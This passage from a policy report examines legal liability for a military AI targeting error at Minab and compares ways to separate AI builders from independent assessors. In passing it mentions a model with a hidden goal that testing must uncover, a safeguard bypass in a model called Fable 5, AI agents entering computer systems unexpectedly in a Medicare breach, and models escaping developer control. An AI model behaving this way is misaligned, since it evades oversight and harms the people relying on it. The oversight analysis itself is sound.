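Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks intelligence and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. Under federal evidence rules, the families generally could not use this feature to prove that the earlier version was defective, because the rules are meant to avoid discouraging repairs. If Palantir denied that such a check was feasible, however, the families could use the feature to show that it was.

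Anthropic's written warnings to the Pentagon would be of limited legal use to the company because they concerned a different danger, fully autonomous weapons. At Minab, people reportedly approved a target that was misidentified in an old record.

Iran is also pursuing the case in court. Vice President Majid Ansari said it had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, took the statement from Iranian state media and did not name the courts. The US government did not appear at a hearing in Tehran, according to Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*. The families may well win in Tehran, but they would struggle to collect any damages abroad because courts elsewhere usually respect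 the immunity of foreign states.

### State and command responsibility

Under international law, the first question is whether the state broke its obligations. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, and the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, provides for compensation when those forces violate the rules. One rule requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States could be held responsible without anyone deciding how much of the fault lay with the analyst, Maven or the commander, since all were part of the same military operation.

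In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the failure to verify the Minab school's status "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reported. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. But the school's visible walls and playground make the conclusion about verification hard to dispute.

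The harder problem is finding a court that can hear the case. In May 1989, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. They settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. The court can hear a case only if both states have consented. The United States ended its general consent in the 1980s and in 2019 withdrew from a friendship treaty that Iran had used in other cases, so Iran has no obvious way to bring a case over Minab there.

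Criminal law deals with individuals. A commander who orders an attack is directly responsible for that order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. The prosecution must show that the commander had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

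This doctrine fits AI poorly because a model cannot form criminal intent and so cannot be a guilty subordinate. A prosecutor has to find a person who committed the underlying crime. An honest mistake about a target is usually not a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in cases of attacks on civilians, but the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. This is why the mission's phrase about negligence matters. An officer who knew the records were years out of date and approved the strike anyway would be in a much worse position than one who had no reason to doubt them.

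Iran says it is considering going to the International Criminal Court. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member, but Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory. The officers involved are more likely to be held liable under US military law, because it punishes negligent dereliction of duty. Past cases suggest that severe punishment is unlikely. After a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that they had not intended to hit a hospital. It punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

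None of these rules is aimed at developers. An executive could in theory be guilty of assisting a war crime, but supplying a general-purpose model without knowing how the military will use it is far from enough for guilt.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think better courts would not solve the problem, because autonomous weapons could cause deaths for which nobody deserves blame. Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he considers three candidates. Blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had disclosed the system's limits, or if the system had learned to act in ways they could not predict. Blaming the commander would be unfair if the commander could not control which targets the weapon chose. The machine cannot be held responsible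 either, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

In *War Torts* (2016), law professor Rebecca Crootof describes a related legal gap. An autonomous weapon might attack civilians without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. The attack would be a serious violation of the law of war, but no one would be guilty of a war crime. Crootof proposes that a state should pay for serious violations by its autonomous weapons even if no individual was at fault, though she does not conclude that states must give up these weapons. The owner of a dangerous business may similarly have to pay for an accident that careful management did not prevent.

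Critics reply that people and institutions create the responsibility gap and can close it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke argues that militaries already divide responsibility among everyone in the chain of command who shapes what a soldier can do, and that they can treat developers and commanders of autonomous weapons the same way. An official who fields a system without testing it is responsible for that decision, even if nobody could have predicted the error. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller add in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that people accept some bridge failures without blaming anyone, provided the risk was tolerable and the engineers did their work properly.

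The evidence so far on Minab supports the institutional reply. If the anonymous officials are right, an analyst saw the change but it never reached a database, Hegseth cut the staff who might have checked, and commanders approved the target. These events could all have happened without an unpredictable machine. The families lack a remedy because of immunity, secrecy and the limits of international courts, all of which governments could change.

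But Minab does not refute Sparrow's argument, which concerns weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose a developer tests such a weapon thoroughly, the government approves a low error rate, the commander uses it within its limits, and it still kills a family because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Schulzke can say who was responsible for accepting the risk, but it would be wrong to punish any of them for the deaths. Sparrow concludes that the weapon should never be used. That seems too strict, because human soldiers also make blameless mistakes that kill civilians, and a weapon that made fewer such mistakes would be an improvement.

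The surviving relatives would still deserve compensation, and Crootof's proposal is the only one of these that directly provides it. It would also give the state a reason to keep looking for faults after everyone had met the agreed standard. But states would have to consent to it, and those with the most autonomous weapons would expect to pay the most.

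## Separating the builder from the assessor

Courts and contracts mostly deal with failures that have already happened. To prevent failures, officials need to learn how a system can fail before they rely on it, preferably from someone who gains nothing from the answer. Governments were trying to get this kind of independent advice long before they bought AI.

### The Air Force and the Aerospace Corporation

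In 1954 the US Air Force had too few engineers of its own to direct the engineering of its first intercontinental missile, the Atlas. It hired Ramo-Wooldridge, a new company founded by Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, who had left Hughes Aircraft the year before. The company set technical requirements for the missile's manufacturers and then checked their work.

This gave it power over its potential competitors and detailed knowledge of their designs, so the Air Force barred it from making hardware for the missiles. But the founders also wanted to manufacture. In 1958 the company merged with Thompson Products, a parts maker that had financed it, and put its missile work into a subsidiary called Space Technology Laboratories. Rival manufacturers doubted that a subsidiary would keep their secrets from its parent. In 1959 a House committee recommended turning the subsidiary into a nonprofit.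 Instead, the Air Force set up a separate nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, in June 1960 and moved much of the work there. Space Technology Laboratories kept some missile work and was free to compete for hardware contracts.

Aerospace has no shareholders and sells no rockets or satellites, so it gains nothing by approving a bad one or by steering the requirements toward its own product. It is now a federally funded research and development center, a private organization that works closely with a government sponsor. The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires such centers to be free of organizational conflicts of interest and bars them from using their privileged access to compete with private companies. In return, they can see other companies' proprietary data. Aerospace still needs the builders' drawings and test results, but the government can require the builders by contract to provide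 them.

The government pays for a second set of engineers, now more than 4,000 people at Aerospace, and cannot easily open their work to competition. A House subcommittee criticized the corporation's spending in 1965. Aerospace has no reason to please a manufacturer, but it gets most of its income from the military and so has some reason to avoid offending the military.

An independent assessor can still check the wrong thing. In April 1999 a Titan IV rocket left a military communications satellite in a useless orbit, a loss of more than $1 billion. An engineer had entered −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 in the software of the rocket's upper stage. The program had independent software reviewers, but they verified the value in the design, not the one loaded for flight. An assessor of military AI could make the same mistake by testing a model as the developer supplies it, without the prompts,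 filters and video compression that the integrator adds.

### The Atomic Energy Commission split

A 1954 law gave the US Atomic Energy Commission, a government agency, a conflict of interest by making it responsible for both promoting nuclear power and licensing the plants. By the early 1970s critics, including some of its own engineers, thought it was playing down doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished it in 1974. Licensing and inspection went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

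After the split, regulators no longer had to defend their own agency's plans for more reactors, but most of them came from the old commission and kept its habits. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water, and part of the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and operators there had made a similar mistake without serious damage. The NRC knew about the Ohio incident but had not made sure that operators at other plants learned from it. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the NRC still had some of its predecessor's promotional attitude toward nuclear power.

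The Pentagon has not separated building AI from assessing it. The CDAO is supposed to speed up adoption and also oversees Maven's program office. The Federation of American Scientists policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI and relies too much on vendor-led tests. It recommends putting the CDAO in charge of creating better benchmarks. The department does need common tests, but this would give the job of assessing AI to the office responsible for promoting it.

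The memo also describes a pilot project, begun in February 2024, in which Scale AI helps the Pentagon develop tests for military models. The company is also building AI tools for the US commands in Europe and the Pacific. Ramo-Wooldridge was in much the same position in the 1950s, except that it was banned from producing hardware.

### Aircraft certification after 2020

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress let Boeing's employees keep certifying aircraft on the government's behalf but changed how the government supervises them. The FAA did not have enough specialists to take over all the work. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the FAA approves each employee a manufacturer picks for this role and assigns advisers to them. Managers who improperly pressure these employees can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical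 information, including details of software that can move the controls without a pilot's command.

This reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because the manufacturer still pays the people who check its aircraft. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the 2020 act reported that some Boeing employees doubted they could raise safety concerns without retaliation. A month earlier, a door plug had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because factory workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The act focused on design approval and did much less about assembly faults.

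Closer checking has probably also added delay. Two newer versions of the MAX were awaiting certification when the act passed and were still waiting five years later, partly because of a problem with the engines' anti-ice system.

The Pentagon could supervise the engineers whom developers place with military commands in the same way. Each engineer could report faults directly to a named government adviser, and the contract could penalize a developer that punished an engineer for doing so. The engineers would still work for the developer, but its managers could no longer stop their reports.

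### The Pentagon's operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the military services to judge weapons they were eager to buy. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. A major weapon normally cannot go into full production until the director has reported on whether it works under realistic conditions. In 1985, after field tests that the new office helped to assess, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York, a computerized anti-aircraft gun on which the Army had already spent $1.8 billion.

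In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Toh and Gledhill (2025) explain why operational tests should stay separate from developmental ones. Developmental tests are meant to find design flaws while engineers can still correct them, and the builder has to be closely involved. Operational tests determine whether troops can use the finished product in combat. A Senate proposal in 2025 would have blurred the distinction and relied heavily on companies to do their own testing.

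The office needs little from a developer to measure an AI system's errors. Testers can count how often a model misidentifies a truck as a launcher without seeing the model's weights, as long as they have the working system, trained operators and video of known vehicles. They would need the developer's help to find out why the errors occur, but Toh and Gledhill point out that technology contractors often disclose little about how they train and refine their models.

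The law also bars a contractor's employees from taking part in operational tests of its own major weapons, unless they would help run or maintain the system in combat. Engineers placed with combat commands might fall under that exception. Letting them take part would make the test more realistic, but they should not score the results.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The services do run most of the tests themselves, but the office exists to check their work. The office now has nearly six systems to cover per staff member, up from about three. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous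 Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Government testing and early access

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests leading models for dangers such as helping users carry out cyberattacks. It neither sells AI nor buys weapons, so it is formally more independent than anyone at the Pentagon, but it is small and unsettled. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it had $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its results. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

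Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Supporters think the change could bring the center more influence and money. Critics fear that officials might soften its findings to suit the industry. Neither effect is visible yet, but if the center no longer publishes its findings, outsiders would struggle to notice changes to them.

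The center can test a public model without permission, as any customer can. It needs the company's cooperation to test an unreleased model, or a military version with fewer safeguards. It may also need the weights, as the experiment with a hidden goal suggests.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to provide some of this access. Developers would open their strongest models to the government up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in Lawfare. *United States*, a guide for businesses by Tam, describes the framework as one for cybersecurity evaluations. A month of testing might have exposed the bypass in Fable 5 before its release, which would have been far better than a withdrawal order at 90 minutes' notice. Such testing would be unlikely to reveal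 that a model mislabels trucks in infrared video, because a civilian cybersecurity tester has no reason to check for this and probably has no suitable footage.

Companies may feel pressure to take part in the voluntary framework because the government has shown that it can force a model off the market. That pressure makes access more likely but also gives the administration more influence over developers. The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to explain how the framework works, so outsiders cannot tell which models the government has tested or what it found.

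### Auditors whom the developer hires

President Trump prefers that companies police themselves. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with him that relies mainly on internal and external auditors (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). On December 3 six of the companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They also promised controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the Australian Medicare breach.

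An outside auditor doesn't sell the model it assesses, but it still has an interest in keeping the developer as a client. AI developers can limit what evaluators see or stop using them. A similar conflict of interest can weaken financial audits. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 by forbidding auditors to sell most consulting services to the companies they audit and creating a board to inspect them.

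California has begun to build something similar for AI. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that one new law sets up a framework for independent verification organizations and another creates a registry of auditors with standards for their independence. A state cannot tell the Pentagon what to test, but the Pentagon could hire auditors who had met California's standards. To judge a system such as Maven, they would still need security clearances and military data, without which they could report only on how the developer's general model behaves.

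### Evaluators inside the companies

Three members of Congress have proposed placing government testers inside AI developers. They introduced the plan in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and published a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the testers would evaluate models before a company used them internally or released them. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider it the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI. The other two, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would rely on independent verification organizations.

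Of all the arrangements, this one would do the most to limit the developer's control over information. An evaluator working inside the company could see a fault in an early version months before the Pentagon received the system, and could notice which tests the company chose not to run. In the Medicare case, a government evaluator with access to the security team's reports could have alerted Australia about four weeks before OpenAI's email did.

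The evaluators would still depend on the company for access, and they might come to adopt its point of view. The NRC has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s and, to reduce this risk, limits how long each may stay at one plant. AI evaluators would face an extra temptation, because the company they inspect could offer them a job at several times their salary. A ban on taking such a job for a year or two would help, but it would also make recruitment harder.

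On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). An earlier draft bill from Anthropic would require registered outside evaluators to report certain imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains, the government could then ask a federal judge to stop a model, but only over a threat of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so a targeting error that killed a hundred civilians would not qualify. A company that helps write the rules for its own assessment has an obvious interest in where the thresholds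 fall.

The SAFE AI Act could miss faults in military systems, because evaluators would test the model at the developer's office and some faults may appear only when the integrator connects it to a particular sensor. The sponsors have not yet introduced the bill. Once it passed, the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to stop a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

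### The fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill

The annual defense authorization bill would deal with military systems directly, but it has no final text yet, and any of its AI provisions could change or disappear. The House passed its version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate had failed to begin debate on its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Negotiations were continuing in late November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*), and lawmakers were also trying to attach limits on chip exports to the final bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

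The Senate committee's version goes further on testing. According to the Arms Control Association, autonomous weapons and related AI systems would have to let operators intervene or shut them down, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The operational test office would have to make sure that the systems work against an enemy who adapts. Congress would be giving the office a large new task while the administration tries to cut its budget by two-thirds, and the requirement would have little effect without the money to carry it out.

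Both versions include a system for reporting AI incidents. The Senate committee's repository would cover failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The House program would also track vulnerabilities through to a remedy. Another provision in the House bill would speed up the approval and deployment of models (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*), which would make a working incident system more necessary.

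Such a repository will succeed only if people dare to use it. In the 1970s, the FAA wanted pilots to report their own mistakes, but many feared it would punish them. So since 1976, NASA has collected the reports and removed the names. An operator who nearly approved a strike on the wrong truck may be just as reluctant to tell the command that writes their performance reviews. The Pentagon could have the test office, rather than the program offices, collect the reports.

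An assessor also needs the right to inspect the product's internals. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that both the House and Senate bills would give the government broader rights to technical data by default, to help the military repair what it buys. The Senate's version is narrower and does not settle how those rights would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. A developer working under an integrator is usually a commercial supplier or subcontractor.

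### A review body inside the developer

A developer could also separate the people who judge a contract from those who sell it. A former Google DeepMind researcher has proposed one detailed design, a seven-member body that would report to the company's chief scientist. At least four members would come from AI research and two from the teams that work with government. The seventh would be someone from outside AI research, such as a specialist in the law of war. Members would not judge contracts that their own teams had negotiated.

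The body would check contracts against two limits: human control over each use of force, and no profiling of people who are not already under investigation. It would normally have ten business days for each review, which could be extended by ten more, and it could not block a contract. A yearly report to the company's AI staff would include the number of times the chief executive had overruled it. Management would have to give the same employees 30 days' notice before abolishing the body, so that it could not do so without their knowledge.

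An internal safety body would be cheap and quick, and its members would know the model better than any outsider could. It would weaken the influence of sales staff, but everyone on it would still work for the company. The design treats the body's deliberations as confidential legal advice, which encourages members to be frank but keeps most of their findings from officials and from injured people who sue. A Pentagon official would therefore gain little unless the company agreed to pass on each safety finding.

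The design also conflicts with current government policy. It would allow targeting work only where the company can monitor the system and suspend service within 72 hours. Claude could not have run in Maven on those terms, because Anthropic had no such access. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to prevent vendors from suspending critical systems without approval, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives a developer reason to fear exclusion if it insists on such terms. The internal review is the part most likely to survive a negotiation, because it requires nothing from the government.

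### Delay, secrecy and scarce expertise

Hegseth's main objection to more testing would be delay. Suppose a full field test takes two months and the developer releases a better model every three. A command that waits for each test will get each model two months late. In the launcher example, the older version missed more real launchers, so the delay could lead to deaths.

Most updates do not need a full field test. An independent team could keep a set of several hundred labeled clips, run every new version on it within a day, and save the full test for a new sensor, a new use or a surprising result. The developer must never see the clips, so the team could not rely on the test data that the department shares under the 2025 contracts and would need to collect some of its own and replace it regularly. A quick test would miss rare faults, and the command would have to accept that risk or restrict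 the system until the full test was complete.

The military does not want outsiders to see its targets, and developers do not want rivals to learn how they train their models. Aerospace has handled both problems for more than sixty years with cleared staff who see several competitors' designs and work for none of them. Its example suggests that secrecy does not justify doing without assessors, though they should be chosen carefully. The operational test office also sends classified findings to Congress, so an assessor can answer to somebody outside the Pentagon without publishing a weapon's weaknesses.

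The shortage of experts is harder to solve. If each tester costs $400,000 a year in salary and overheads, the Commerce center's budget would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing. Developers can pay the best testers far more. A nonprofit could pay above the civil service scale, which was one reason for creating organizations like Aerospace. A single team could also serve all the military services. Much of the work also requires skills other than model building. An experienced image analyst can tell a launcher from a truck, and a statistician can say how many clips make a fair sample. But finding a deliberately hidden behavior takes rare expertise and deep access, and the government will probably still need the developers' help with that for some time.

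### Which failures each arrangement might have prevented

The table assumes that each arrangement has the staff and access it needs, which the test office and the Commerce center currently lack. "Version 8" is the hypothetical model that mislabels trucks.

| Arrangement | Might have prevented | Would not have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit adviser, as at Aerospace | Thiokol's reversal before the Challenger launch, if NASA had also heard from engineers with no customer to please | The Titan software error of 1999, which independent reviewers missed |
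| Separate agencies for promotion and safety | Emil Michael assessing Anthropic as a risk while negotiating with it | Three Mile Island, where the new regulator did not spread a known warning |
| Supervised company employees, as in the 2020 aviation act | The FAA not learning of Boeing's 2012 simulator result | The missing bolts on the 737 MAX 9 |
| Operational test office | Version 8 reaching users; staff at Central Command expecting Maven to flag old records, if testers had tried some | The cuts to the team that might have reviewed the Minab school |
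| Commerce Department testing with early access | The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5, if testers had found the bypass first | Version 8 or Minab, which involved military data |
| Auditors hired by the developer | The Medicare breach, if they had found the weak controls on OpenAI's agents | Faults that appear only on a classified network |
| Government evaluators inside the developer | The late warning to Australia | Version 8, if the integrator's video compression caused the fault |
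| Incident reports and targeting records, as in the defense bills | A second command repeating the first one's mistake with version 8 | The first mistake, or one that nobody reports |
| Review body inside the developer | A company supplying a model for targeting without considering whether people would control each strike | An old database entry at Minab, or a chief executive who overrules the body |
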